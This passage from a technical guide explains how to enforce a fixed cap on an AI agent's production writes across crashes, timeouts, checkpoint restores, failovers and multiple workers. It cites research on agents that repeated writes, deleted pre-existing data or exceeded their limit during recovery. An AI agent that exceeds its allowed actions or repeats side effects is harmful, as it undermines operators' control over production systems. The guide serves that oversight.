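Four of these crashes leave the same record, so the record doesn't show whether the rollback happened. If the checkout system honours keys, recovery can resend the request with the saved key. This returns the original result if the rollback already happened. If it didn't, the resend may carry it out now, perhaps hours late, so recovery should check that the shop still wants the rollback before resending.

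The enforcement point has to write the mark before it sends the request. If it sent the request first, a crash between the two steps would leave the state as `reserved` even though the rollback had already happened, and recovery would refund the write.

Recovery also has to allow for a worker that is slow rather than dead. Two conditional updates prevent it from cancelling an action that B is about to send:

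```sql
-- Before sending: continue only if this changes a row.
UPDATE actions SET state = 'sent'
WHERE session_id = 'checkout-fix'
  AND action_key = 'k-b2' AND state = 'reserved';

-- During recovery: return the write only if this changes a row.
UPDATE actions SET state = 'cancelled'
WHERE session_id = 'checkout-fix'
  AND action_key = 'k-b2' AND state = 'reserved';
```

Only one of these updates can succeed. If recovery's update succeeds first, B can no longer send the request. If B's does, recovery has to keep the reservation. The second update belongs in the same transaction as the one that lowers the reserved count.

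If a process dies between marking a request and sending it, this order may count the request against the agent's limit even though it was never sent. Recording writes only afterwards is worse because it misses writes that did happen, as it did in the shop's first crash.

### Durable execution may run a step twice

Many developers leave crash recovery to a durable-execution system, such as the workflow platform Temporal, or LangGraph with checkpoints turned on. The system logs each finished step and its result. After a crash, it runs the program again from some starting point, taking the results of finished steps from the log instead of running them again. An unfinished step has no result in the log, so it may run again even if it has already changed something.

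*Durable execution*, a page in LangChain's LangGraph documentation, warns that a resumed workflow doesn't continue from the line where it stopped, and tells developers to put each side effect in a separate task. Suppose one task adds five servers and the process crashes after the third. The whole task runs again, and the shop ends up with eight new servers. If each server has its own task and the crash comes before the third is logged, only the third runs again. The fourth and fifth then run once each, for a total of six.

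Separate tasks therefore limit the damage but don't prevent it. LangChain also recommends making workflows idempotent. A saved key does that for the sixth server, as long as an earlier step created the key and finished.

Developers can sometimes choose whether to risk running a step twice or not completing it. AWS's durable-execution kit reruns an interrupted step by default. For card payments and one-off text messages, AWS recommends an at-most-once setting, combined with a no-retry rule if the step must never be attempted again. This avoids a duplicate payment but may leave the payment unmade, so the reserved amount should keep counting against the cap until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

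Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which is still a pre-release, makes the developer choose whether each agent step runs as an Activity, which Temporal retries according to a policy, or inside the workflow, where the code must be deterministic. A production write belongs in an Activity, because Temporal replays workflow code to rebuild its state. The Activity's retry policy adds another retry layer for the operator to switch off or count.

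An agent that writes its own code can repeat finished work even without a crash. Suppose its script adds a server, changes a setting and then stops on a programming error. The agent fixes the bug and runs the whole script again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. They found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one write call, and in 70.6% of these cases the agent repeated the earlier writes.

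Some of these repeats are harmless. Trofimov and Novikov checked a sample against the apps' databases and estimate that 24.6% of confirmed half-finished blocks led to a harmful recovery, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated something. The others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and many came from older models such as GPT-4o, so the rate for a current agent at the shop could be quite different. But an ordinary bug is enough to cause the problem, which is another reason to count each write inside a script separately.

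### Keep the counter out of the checkpoint

A checkpoint can also take an agent backwards, for example when an operator sees that it has gone wrong and restores an earlier state. Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint after 12 writes, the agent makes five more, and the operator then restores the checkpoint. What the agent may do next depends on where the count was:

| Where the count is kept | Count after the restore | Writes still allowed | Possible total |
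|---|---|---|---|
| In the process's memory | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| In the checkpoint | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| In a separate database | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The problem with keeping the write count inside the checkpoint is easy to miss in testing, because the count survives an ordinary restart. The count is wrong only when the restored checkpoint is older than the last write. If each restore drops the last eight writes from the count, an agent with a limit of 20 that uses its full allowance every time could reach 44 writes after three restores.

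The counter must be stored outside the restored state because the servers and releases are outside it too. In *Agent libOS*, for example, restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo external effects, and the runtime keeps its record of them. The table of actions and keys also has to stay outside. If a restore deleted the row for a `sent` action, the enforcement point would lose both the reservation and the key needed to check what happened.

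The restored conversation doesn't include the agent's last five writes, so the agent may repeat them as new actions. The cap would stop it after three, but those three changes could still be unwanted. The harness should therefore add the missing writes to the restored conversation.

Restoring the counter's own database from an old backup causes the same error. After such a restore, the shop should block the session until someone has compared the count with the checkout system's history.

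### How a timeout refund turns two payments into three

Zhu and Wang show what goes wrong when recovery treats a timeout as a failure. Their example has a cap of two payments, with one unit for each of two workers:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A reserves its unit and sends a payment request. The reply gets lost.
3. A's controller times out, declares A dead and refunds its unit.
4. B receives the refunded unit and makes a second payment.
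5. A's original payment goes through, for a total of three.

The mistake is in step 3, because a timeout doesn't prove that A's payment will never happen. A check on the allocations doesn't detect this, because the budget never has more than two units allocated at once.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving every action one of five states:

| State | Meaning | Effect on the allowance |
|---|---|---|
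| Reserved | Saved, but not yet cleared to leave | Holds the reservation |
| Indeterminate | May have reached the service | Holds the reservation |
| Committed | The service has confirmed the effect | Uses the actual amount and returns the rest |
| Verified aborted | Proof exists that the effect never happened and can't happen later | Returns the reservation |
| Forfeited | Someone has given up finding out | Uses the full reservation permanently |

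A timeout, a dead process or an expired lease never moves an action out of the indeterminate state. After step 2, therefore, one unit of the cap is committed and one is indeterminate, so none is left for B and the total can't reach three.

There are only three safe ways to resolve an indeterminate action. The service can provide an authenticated receipt for that exact request, which settles the action. It can prove that it never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives later, which releases the reservation. Or an administrator can permanently retire the reserved unit, which is not restored even if later evidence shows that no payment took place.

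The service could use a fencing token to identify and reject late requests from an old worker. That isn't enough on its own, because the service may still be processing a payment it accepted before it began rejecting that worker's requests.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype with two processes and separate databases. They killed processes nine times over ten scenarios, including crashes just before and just after the main database commits, and an independent checker found no broken limit. When they added the timeout refund, the checker detected the overspending. They also searched all 16,592 states of a small model with two units and two workers. The safe rules never failed, while the refund rule failed within a few steps. These tests are good evidence for the rules themselves, but they relied on a purpose-built gateway that can block old requests and issue receipts. An operator can't assume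 that a real payment or deployment service can do the same.

### What uncertainty costs

Continuing to count actions that may not have happened uses up allowance. If one write in ten times out and the shop never learns what happened, 20 reservations produce about 18 confirmed writes. That may be acceptable, but timeouts tend to cluster. An incident agent works when systems are already failing, and ten timeouts in five minutes would use half its allowance, possibly without changing the checkout.

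The operator can limit this loss by stopping the agent after two or three uncertain writes and resolving them before letting it continue. A person who checks the server pool may be able to tell whether an action happened when the software can't. Before releasing a reservation, they still need evidence that the old request can't take effect later. An operator who only wants the agent to continue should record a top-up instead.

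After a crash, *Agent libOS* still counts an ambiguous call at its maximum and doesn't send it again. A developer can add a lookup that requests a receipt from a particular service. The runtime uses this lookup before clearing old reservations, because the result can determine which ones it may release. Without a lookup, an unresolved call stops a long-running task from continuing automatically.

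*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) goes further and allows a controlled replacement. Suppose a user has approved one reimbursement email. If the reply gets lost, sending a new email could deliver two. AID-Guard keeps the original reservation counted against the limit until it has either a final result or both a certificate that nothing happened and a block on later delivery. It can then release the reservation or transfer it to one replacement, but not both. A replacement that takes over the reservation doesn't use a second unit of the limit.

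This works only if the receiving service gives each request a stable identity, offers a way to close that request permanently, reliably reports whether the effect happened, and keeps the answer for as long as recovery might need it. Cancelling the retry on the agent's side isn't enough, because the first request may already be on its way. If a service lacks these features, AID-Guard does what *Agent libOS* does and keeps counting the uncertain action against the limit.

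Some existing services come close. Tong and colleagues used Stripe's test mode, where a payment has an identity before anyone confirms it. In 30 trials, they cancelled the first payment, checked that Stripe rejected a later confirmation, and made exactly one replacement. In another ten trials, the software crashed after Stripe cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation. On restart, it did not make a replacement until it had looked up the cancellation.

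They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation won every time, so the trials didn't cover the harder case where the payment gets through first. The shop's equivalent would be a deployment system that can permanently cancel a rollback by its key. If that system reports that the rollback has already happened, the enforcement point settles the action instead of replacing it.

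### Hold effects back where the task allows it

Sending fewer requests before the agent has finished deciding also reduces the number of doubtful actions. *Atomix* does this by sorting effects into types. In its travel example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations happen immediately because the agent can cancel them. Atomix queues the email and notifies the agent that it has done so. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

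The Atomix researchers tested this on workflows that ended in an email but should have stopped before sending it, because a tool had failed, for example, or the agent's information was out of date. Each method had 500 chances to send an email wrongly:

| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo afterwards | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 |

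Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, so the delay seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. In a separate test with frequent faults, replaying from a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, with agents cleanly finishing 53% of 30 retail tasks compared with 57% for Atomix. A developer who tested only task completion could miss the difference in what the two methods send out.

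*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the delay to a whole task. It makes file changes in a private copy and puts outside actions in an outbox, a stored list of requests waiting to be sent. It checks the combined result before releasing anything. Just before the release, it saves a manifest of the pending changes so that it can compare them with the actual state when recovering from a crash.

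After a crash, Cordon cancels a task that had only been prepared and repeats an interrupted check. If commands had partly run, it requests a manual review. It resends an action that has left the outbox only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

Delaying actions in an outbox helps enforce a cap because an action that never left the outbox cannot have happened. The enforcement point can safely return that action's reservation, provided that cancelling the action also stops any later release. It should still reserve a write against the cap when the agent queues the action, because otherwise the cap may be full by the time the action is due to be sent.

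Once a request has left the outbox, it can again be unclear whether it took effect. Atomix releases held actions one after another, so a failure can leave only some of them done. Its prototype runs in a single process, and the paper doesn't claim full protection against duplicates after a crash. Many of the shop's writes also can't wait. The agent can hold a message to customers until the end, but it has to add a server and see whether the checkout recovers before it can choose the next step.

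### Undoing an action doesn't restore the cap

When an agent has exceeded its limit, it can try to compensate by refunding a payment or removing an extra server. Database researchers use the term "saga" for a sequence of steps that each have a matching undo. Compensation may be the best way to repair the damage, but the agent has still exceeded its limit. If the shop's agent has made 21 writes and then removes the extra server, the removal counts as its 22nd write.

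Li's benchmark follows the same principle and counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it. Zhu and Wang likewise treat each compensation as a new effect that needs its own permission and counts separately against the budget. If the system subtracted undone actions from the count, an agent could keep adding and removing servers without ever reaching 20.

Compensation also requires knowing which actions took effect, and the agent may not know this after a crash. Trofimov and Novikov found three recoveries in which an agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before its run began. At the shop, suppose worker A asks for a server, gets no reply and removes one from the pool to be safe. If the request never arrived, A has removed a server that was already handling customers. The checkout now has one server fewer than before, and the enforcement point has counted two writes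 against the limit.

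## Keep one authoritative count: databases, consensus and leases

Reserving, retrying and recovering safely all depend on the enforcement point having the true count. For most agents, one row in one database is enough. Keeping the count correct is harder when that database fails and a copy takes over, because the copy may lack the latest reservations.

### Start with one database

Suppose the shop keeps its count in a single PostgreSQL database, and workers A, B and C send every reservation there. One machine can easily handle the load. Stripe, for example, once ran all its rate limiters on a single Redis node, as Brandur recounts in *Scaling a High-traffic Rate Limiting Stack with Redis Cluster*.

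The database has to write each reservation to disk before confirming it. If it then crashes and restarts with the disk intact, the count is still right, and the only effect is that the agent can't make production writes while the database is down.

In-memory databases need more care because a restart can erase their data. *Replication*, a page in the documentation for the Redis-compatible database Valkey, describes a primary (the server that accepts changes) that doesn't save its data to disk. If the primary crashes and restarts empty, its replicas copy the empty dataset over their own. The Redis script shown earlier would then refuse every call, but if the harness automatically created any missing record, the agent would get a new allowance of 20.

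GitHub had a similar problem with an old rate limiter for its API. The limiter kept its counts in a cache that also held other data. When the cache filled up, it sometimes discarded counts that were still in use, so some clients got a fresh allowance too early.

The replacement checked the limit on a replica but updated the count on the primary. It then refused some clients' requests while reporting that they had 5,000 left, because the replica still held the previous period's count. With a cap that never refills, the count mostly rises, so an old copy would usually be too low and let extra writes through instead. The shop should therefore check and reserve in one operation on the primary.

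One database is enough if the shop can manage without the agent's writes while that database is down. It shouldn't be the checkout's database, because the incident the agent is trying to fix could then stop the counter too.

### How a failover reopens a spent cap

A standby copy can shorten an outage, but it must have every reservation that the old primary confirmed. Many databases don't guarantee this by default. Valkey's replication is asynchronous, which means that the primary replies to the client without waiting for its replicas. That allows the following sequence:

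1. The primary and its replica both show 17 writes.
2. Workers A, B and C reserve one write each. The primary confirms all three, and its count reaches 20.
3. The primary fails before the three reservations reach the replica.
4. The system promotes the replica, which still shows 17.
5. The workers make the three writes they reserved, then reserve and make three more, for a total of 23.

The overshoot can be as large as the number of confirmed reservations lost in the failover, and another failover can add to it. Any idempotency keys stored with those reservations disappear too.

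According to Valkey's *Cluster specification*, this loss is usually hard to observe when a primary fails suddenly, because the primary sends its reply and its updates to the replicas at about the same time. A partition leaves a longer window for loss. Suppose a partition cuts off the primary and worker C from most of the cluster. The primary keeps accepting C's reservations until a configured timeout passes. The majority then promotes a replica, and once the network recovers, the new primary's data replaces the old primary's. Every reservation C made after the partition began may be lost. Redis Sentinel, a separate failover tool, has the same weakness. There is "always a window for losing acknowledged writes", according to Sentinel's documentation, as quoted in Jepsen's *Redis Raft 1b3fbf6*.

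The `WAIT` command makes the loss less likely by waiting until a chosen number of replicas have confirmed the change. Redis warns that `WAIT` doesn't block inside a script, so the harness has to send it after the reservation script. The command returns the number of replicas reached even if it's too low, so the harness has to check that number before acting. Even after a successful `WAIT`, a failover can lose the reservation, for example if the system promotes a replica that hadn't confirmed it.

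Amazon's managed in-memory database, ElastiCache, supports synchronous and asynchronous writes. According to AWS's *Consistency*, with synchronous writes the service saves each change in a log spread over several data centres before it replies, and the data stays consistent through a failover. With asynchronous writes, a failure can lose up to 10 seconds of confirmed changes. Three busy workers could reserve all 20 writes in that time, so a badly timed failover could erase those reservations and let the agent make 40 writes.

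SQL databases vary in the same way, so the operator should check both how the database replicates and which copy it promotes. If only asynchronous replication is available, the shop can either turn off automatic failover or block the session after each failover until someone has compared the count with the checkout system's history, as it would after restoring a backup.

### How consensus protects a reservation

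A consensus protocol ensures that a replacement server has every confirmed reservation. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, which is easier to understand than Paxos, an older protocol that gives an equivalent result. Each server keeps a log of commands, and all the servers run the same commands in the same order, so they arrive at the same count.

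Suppose the shop uses five servers, one of which is the leader, and the agent has made 19 writes:

1. The enforcement point sends the leader a command to reserve one write if there is room.
2. The leader adds the command to its log as entry 58 and sends it to the other four servers.
3. Two of them store it. Together with the leader, that makes three out of five, which is a majority, so the entry now counts as committed.
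4. The leader runs the command, which raises the count to 20, and confirms the reservation.
5. The other servers run the same command once they learn of the commit.

If worker B's request for the same write is entry 59, every server grants entry 58 and refuses entry 59. The servers check for room when they run each command, so two requests can't both pass the check on an old count.

If the leader crashes, a new leader needs votes from three of the five servers. At least three servers stored entry 58, and 3 + 3 is more than 5, so at least one voter has the entry. That voter rejects any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so a server that lacks the reservation can't become leader. A majority of n servers is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, so three servers can tolerate one failure and five can tolerate two.

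Some details of Raft are easy to get wrong, which is a good reason to use an existing implementation. For example, an entry from an earlier term can be on a majority of servers and still be overwritten by a later leader. A Raft leader therefore counts copies only of entries from its own term, and committing one of those also commits everything before it.

Retries still need keys under Raft, because if the leader crashes after the commit but before it replies, a retry could reserve a second write. Eli's *Implementing Raft* quotes a remedy from a longer version of the Raft paper, which is to give every command a unique serial number. The shop's action keys already serve this purpose.

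### What consensus costs

Each reservation normally takes one round trip between the leader and a majority. In 2014, Ongaro and Ousterhout put the time for this at 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, depending on the storage. Servers in distant regions would take longer, but the delay is still small compared with a model call that takes several seconds.

Reservations also stop while the servers replace a failed leader. In one test, Ongaro and Ousterhout crashed the leader of a five-server group 1,000 times. With suitable timeouts, the longest time without a leader was 513 milliseconds.

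Losing a majority is more serious. If three of the five servers fail, or a worker can reach only two of them, that worker can't get a reservation. A leader on the smaller side of a partition may still receive requests, but it can't commit them. The operator has to decide in advance what the agent should do when it can't get a reservation.

| Design | What a failover can lose | When reservations stop |
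|---|---|---|
| One database, no standby | No failover; the count survives if the disk does | Until the database restarts |
| Asynchronous replica | Recently confirmed reservations | During the failover |
| Synchronous replica | Nothing, if the system promotes only a complete copy | During the failover, and in some setups whenever the replica is unreachable |
| Five servers with consensus | No committed reservations | During an election, or when fewer than three servers can communicate |

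The shop can start with one database and move to a managed synchronous or consensus-based one if the downtime becomes a problem. It has little reason to set up its own five-server group just to count 20 writes, but it may already have such a group if it runs Kubernetes. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, stores its configuration in etcd, a small database built on Raft.

Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, subjected etcd 3.4.3, a 2019 release, to faults including crashes, pauses, partitions and wrong clocks. It found no consistency errors in ordinary reads, writes and transactions, though such tests can't prove that no bugs exist. An etcd transaction can compare stored values but can't do arithmetic on them, so the enforcement point would have to compute the new total itself and save it with compare-and-swap.

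### When workers have to agree

Consensus is a complex way to maintain a small number, so it's useful to know when workers can do without it. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) answers this for accounts that hold money. A cap resembles such an account, with the remaining allowance as the balance and each reservation as a withdrawal.

In the consensus problem, each process proposes a value, and all the processes that don't crash must decide on the same proposed value. The consensus number of a type of object is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using objects of that type plus ordinary shared memory, which supports only reads and writes. Ordinary memory alone has consensus number 1, so it isn't enough for even two processes to agree.

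The result assumes that processes share memory, run at unpredictable speeds and may crash. It applies to wait-free algorithms, in which every process that keeps running must finish its operations no matter what happens to the others.

Guerraoui and colleagues prove that an account with one owner has consensus number 1. The owner decides the order of its own withdrawals, and everyone else can only pay money in. If the owner's view of the balance is out of date, it can only be too low, so spending against it is safe.

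An account that k processes can withdraw from has consensus number k. To show that it is at least k, Guerraoui and colleagues start the account with 2k units and have process p try to withdraw 2k − p. For the shop's three workers, the balance is 6, and they try to withdraw 5, 4 and 3:

- The two smallest withdrawals add up to 7, which is more than 6, so only one worker can succeed.
- The balance left over is 1, 2 or 3, which identifies the worker that succeeded.

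Each worker writes down its proposal before it tries to withdraw. Afterwards, all three read the balance, see who succeeded and adopt that worker's proposal. They have reached consensus using only the account and ordinary memory. To complete the proof, Guerraoui and colleagues build the account out of objects that solve consensus for k processes, which shows that the account's consensus number is no higher than k.

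This applies directly to a spending cap that three workers share, because model calls cost different amounts. A plain count of production writes is slightly weaker, because every reservation takes one unit. It is closer to test-and-set, an operation with consensus number 2 that sets a flag and reports whether it was already set. With one write left, two workers can use the counter to agree, since the refused worker knows the other succeeded. With three workers, a refused worker sees a count of 20 but can't tell which of the other two got the write.

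Ordinary memory cannot provide even a consensus number of 2, so no wait-free method that only reads and writes a number can fix the race over the last write. If workers may wait for one another, they can build a lock from plain reads and writes, but a worker that crashes while holding it blocks the others forever.

A conditional update in a single database already provides the stronger operation, so the theorem doesn't require the shop to run five servers. The shop needs a replicated consensus protocol only to keep that operation available when the database's machine fails. Workers don't need to agree on each write if each one owns a separate part of the cap.

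Even with a shared account, workers need to agree on the order of their requests only when the remaining balance can't cover them all. If the agent has made 12 writes and the limit leaves room for three more, three workers can each make one in any order. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) describes a payment system that needs consensus only when simultaneous withdrawals would together overspend an account. Checking requests in pairs wouldn't always detect overspending. If two writes are left and three workers each request one, any two requests fit within the limit, but all three together exceed it.

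This wouldn't save the shop any time. The protocol, which also protects against malicious participants, takes five round trips for a single withdrawal, or up to k + 4 for k simultaneous withdrawals that all fit. Raft usually needs one, between the leader and a majority.

### Leases and paused workers

A lease solves the problem of a worker that crashes while holding a lock. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A computer with a 10-second lease on a file can use its copy without asking the server. If someone wants to change the file and the computer is unreachable, the server only has to wait until the lease expires.

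At the shop, a lease might look like a simpler alternative to reservations. Whichever worker holds the lease would be the only one allowed to read the count, make a write and update the count. The lease service gives each new holder a higher number, called a fencing token. Suppose the count is 19:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Worker A gets a 30-second lease with token 7, reads 19 and pauses before sending its write |
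| 30 seconds | A's lease expires |
| 31 seconds | Worker B gets a lease with token 8 and reads 19 |
| 32 seconds | B makes write 20 |
| 40 seconds | A wakes up and sends its write with token 7 |

If the checkout system ignores the tokens, A's request becomes write 21. A can't prevent this by checking its lease just before sending the request, because it could pause between the check and the request. Kleppmann (2016) lists many causes of such pauses, including memory clean-up that has sometimes stopped a program for minutes. The network can also delay a request after the worker sends it. In one GitHub incident, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

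The checkout system can stop the old write by remembering the highest token it has seen. If it stores that token with the server pool, it can check the token and make the change together:

```sql
UPDATE checkout_pool
SET servers = servers + 1, highest_token = 7
WHERE pool_id = 'checkout' AND highest_token <= 7;
```

Once B has used token 8, this update changes nothing. The system that makes the change has to do the check. According to etcd's documentation, its locks can't protect outside resources by themselves, and those resources have to do their own version number checks.

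Jepsen measured how badly such locks can fail without this check. Five processes used etcd locks to update a shared set of numbers, each taking about a second to read the set and write it back with a new number. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the confirmed updates disappeared. Some lock failures happened even without injected faults. A bug worsened the problem by letting etcd give a waiting client the lock without checking whether that client's lease had expired. The developers fixed that bug, but no fix to the lock service can stop a paused client from acting late.

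### What a fencing token can't stop

A fencing token protects the shop only after the checkout system has received it. If A had woken up at 31.5 seconds, its request would have arrived before B's, and the checkout system would have accepted token 7. B had already read 19, so it would then have made write 21. To prevent this, B should present token 8 to the checkout system before reading anything. The checkout system will then reject any request from A that hasn't already arrived.

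Requests that the checkout system accepted earlier are still a problem. Suppose A sends its request at 29 seconds, while its lease is valid, and adding a server takes two minutes. That request stays in progress even after the lease expires and token 8 arrives. B takes over, sees a count of 19 and no new server, and makes another write. Both writes eventually take effect, bringing the total to 21.

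Reserving first solves this. If A had reserved its write before sending it, the total of settled and reserved writes would be 20, and B would be refused. A's reservation remains if its lease expires, just as it does after a timeout.

Reservations keep the cap intact even if two workers both act as though they hold the lease. The lease can still help with other jobs, such as choosing one worker to recover a crashed worker's actions or stopping two workers from changing the release at once. Kleppmann recommends deciding first whether a lock is for efficiency or correctness. If two workers look up the same unfinished action, the shop wastes a little effort, but if both roll back the checkout, it may end up on the wrong release. Rollbacks therefore need a token check or a condition on the current release.

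### Leases depend on clocks

A faulty clock can slow Raft down but can't make it lose a committed reservation. A lease is less robust because the server and the holder use separate clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that the server may give the lease to someone else too early if its clock runs fast, and the holder may keep using an expired lease if its clock runs slow. The opposite errors waste time but aren't dangerous.

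The holder can allow for this by stopping early. In a simplified form of Gray and Cheriton's formula:

safe time for the holder = lease length − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If a lease lasts 30 seconds, delivery takes 0.1 seconds and the allowance for clock error is 1 second, the worker holding the lease should stop after 28.9 seconds. This works only if the clock error has a known limit, and it doesn't help if the worker is paused when the time runs out.

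Clocks can also jump. Kleppmann describes this problem in Redlock, a method that grants a lock to a client when a majority of five Redis servers agree. If client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C, and the clock on C then jumps forward, the lock on C expires early and client 2 can get the lock from C, D and E. Both clients then have a majority. Redlock also has no fencing tokens, so the receiving system can't detect which client is out of date. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion that nobody should use Redlock where correctness depends on the lock.

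The lease service must also honor its existing leases after a restart. Gray and Cheriton suggest storing only the longest lease length and waiting that long before allowing any conflicting work. For the shop, the wait would be 30 seconds.

Fencing tokens need more durable storage, with the same protection against failover as the cap, because they must never repeat or go down. If the shop kept its token counter in an asynchronously replicated database, a failover could erase the record of token 8, and the database could issue it again to worker C. The checkout system would then accept requests from both B and C. In etcd, the revision number of the lock's key can serve as the token, because etcd increases it through Raft with every change.

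## Split the limit between machines and subagents

With a single authoritative count, a worker that can't reach it can't act. Suppose the shop runs workers A, B and C in three regions, each with its own enforcement point, and raises the cap to 30 writes. If the database with the count is in A's region and the links between regions fail, B and C have to stop. A copy of the count in each region would let all three continue, but matching copies alone wouldn't keep them within the cap.

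### A count that every machine can update

Copies of an ordinary number don't merge well. Suppose two machines each have a copy set to 0, and each adds 1. Keeping the larger copy gives 1 instead of 2. Adding the copies gives 2, but if the network delivers one of them twice, the total becomes 3.

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) solves this problem. Preguiça (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, defines it as a data type whose copies can change without coordination and always reach the same state once they have received the same updates. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *A comprehensive study of CRDTs*, describe a counter of this kind that can only go up:

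1. Each copy has one entry per machine.
2. To count an action, a machine adds 1 to its own entry. It never changes the others.
3. When a machine receives another copy, it keeps the larger number for each entry.
4. The total is the sum of the entries.

Suppose A's copy is (4, 1, 0) and B's is (2, 3, 0), because neither has received the other's last two writes. Merging keeps the larger number in each position, which gives (4, 3, 0), a total of 7. A repeated or late message therefore does no harm, and if a copy is lost, the next one includes its counts.

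However, each machine has to save its own entry. If A restarts from an old copy where its entry is 2, but the other machines already have 4 for it, A's next two writes only bring the entry back to 4, so those writes aren't counted. The design also assumes a known set of machines, so a harness that starts new workers has to add an entry for each.

### Why agreeing on the total doesn't enforce the cap

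Suppose a partition separates all three workers before any of them writes. Each worker's copy reads 0, so each can make 30 writes before its copy reaches the cap. If all three do, the copies merge to (30, 30, 30) when the network recovers. The counter then correctly reads 90, which is 60 over the agent's cap.

If n machines lose contact when the agent has made S writes under a cap of C, the worst case is:

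overshoot = (n − 1) × (C − S)

With 24 writes already made, the three workers could still exceed the cap by 12.

This is the same race over the last write, on a larger scale. *Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two pharmacies that fill the same prescription for one box of aspirin at the same time. *A comprehensive study of CRDTs* describes the same problem for a counter that must not fall below zero. Displaying negative values as zero would only hide the error.

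These counters are still useful where it does no harm to apply a limit late or exceed it slightly. *A comprehensive study of CRDTs* suggests them for counting clicks and votes in online polls. The shop could use one for a dashboard, an alert at 24 writes or a soft limit on log searches. While the network works, the overshoot can't exceed what the workers do before they receive each other's updates. If they exchange copies every second and each makes about one write a minute, the overshoot will rarely be more than a write or two.

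### Escrow sets the allowance aside first

To enforce the cap, a machine needs to own part of the allowance before it acts. The idea comes from *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986), which deals with long transactions in a single database. Suppose a program takes an order for stock and then waits for a person to confirm it. Locking the stock count in the meantime would block every other order. An earlier method, Fast Path, checked the count without locking it and again at the end, when the order could still fail.

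O'Neil's method sets the requested quantity aside immediately. The database grants a request only if it can guarantee that the transaction will be free to commit or abort later, in any order relative to those already granted. It stores each reservation with the stock count, so reservations survive a crash. The shop's reservations work in much the same way, since S + R ≤ C must hold even if every reserved write goes ahead. Oracle's database has a similar feature that reserves an amount from a column without making other transactions wait.

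O'Neil's escrow keeps the quantity in one place. The same guarantee can hold across several machines if each receives an escrow share, a part of the cap that only that machine can use.

### The Bounded Counter

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, combine escrow with a CRDT in a design called the Bounded Counter. It records who owns each part of the allowance as well as how much each machine has used. Suppose A starts with all 30 writes and transfers 10 each to B and C. The workers then make 5, 4 and 2 writes:

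| Machine | Starting allowance | Given to A | Given to B | Given to C | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

Each machine works out what it may still spend:

available = starting allowance + received − given away − used

A has 30 + 0 − 20 − 5 = 5 writes left, B has 6 and C has 8. Those 19 writes and the 11 already used add up to 30.

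A worker with enough allowance can act without coordinating first. It should add to its "used" figure when it reserves a write, and calls with uncertain outcomes should continue to count against its share.

The cap holds even when the copies of this table are out of date, for the following reasons:

- Only A changes A's row, so A always knows how much it has used and given away.
- A may not yet know about allowance that B or C has given it. That makes A's estimate too low, never too high.
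- A handles its own requests one at a time, so two calls can't spend the same unit.

This is also why an account with a single owner doesn't need consensus. The numbers in the table only go up, so machines can merge their copies by keeping the larger number in each cell. Balegas and colleagues also wrote a formal specification of the counter, and a checking tool found no violation in any case it generated.

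The original design lets a machine create new allowance by moving the counter away from its limit. For a session cap, only an approved top-up or a properly released reservation should create allowance, because undoing an action doesn't give back the allowance it used.

### What the experiments found

Balegas and colleagues tested the Bounded Counter on the Riak database in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe, with round trips of about 80 to 160 milliseconds between them. In one version, clients updated the record at their local site directly. In the other, a server at each site handled requests in order and saved them in batches.

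The researchers compared these with Riak's ordinary replicated counter, where a client checked the value and then subtracted from it, and with a strongly consistent counter at a single site. The main results were:

- **Delay.** Under light load, the server version took about 2 milliseconds longer than the ordinary counter. Remote clients of the single-site counter had to wait for messages to travel between data centres.
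- **Contention.** When many clients used one counter, 50% of operations on the single-site counter failed with 100 clients and 90% with 200. The client version of the Bounded Counter also slowed down under load, but it handled three times as many operations as the single-site counter. The server version handled more than even the ordinary counter.
- **Behaviour near the limit.** Five clients used up a counter that started at 6,000. Most requests stayed fast, but a few were slow because a site had to fetch more allowance, especially towards the end. Once the allowance was gone, each site could refuse requests without asking the others.
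- **Overshoot.** In another test that started at 6,000, only the ordinary counter let clients exceed the limit. The more clients there were, the more they overspent.

The high failure rates came from conditional writes that collided, as compare-and-swap attempts do. The SQL update shown earlier makes workers wait briefly for their turn instead, so these rates aren't evidence against central counters in general.

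The experiments also tested the Bounded Counter under load rather than during network failures, so the case for using it in a partition depends mostly on the argument about who owns each row. For the shop, how the counter behaves in a partition matters more than its speed, since model calls take far longer than reservations.

### When a busy worker runs out

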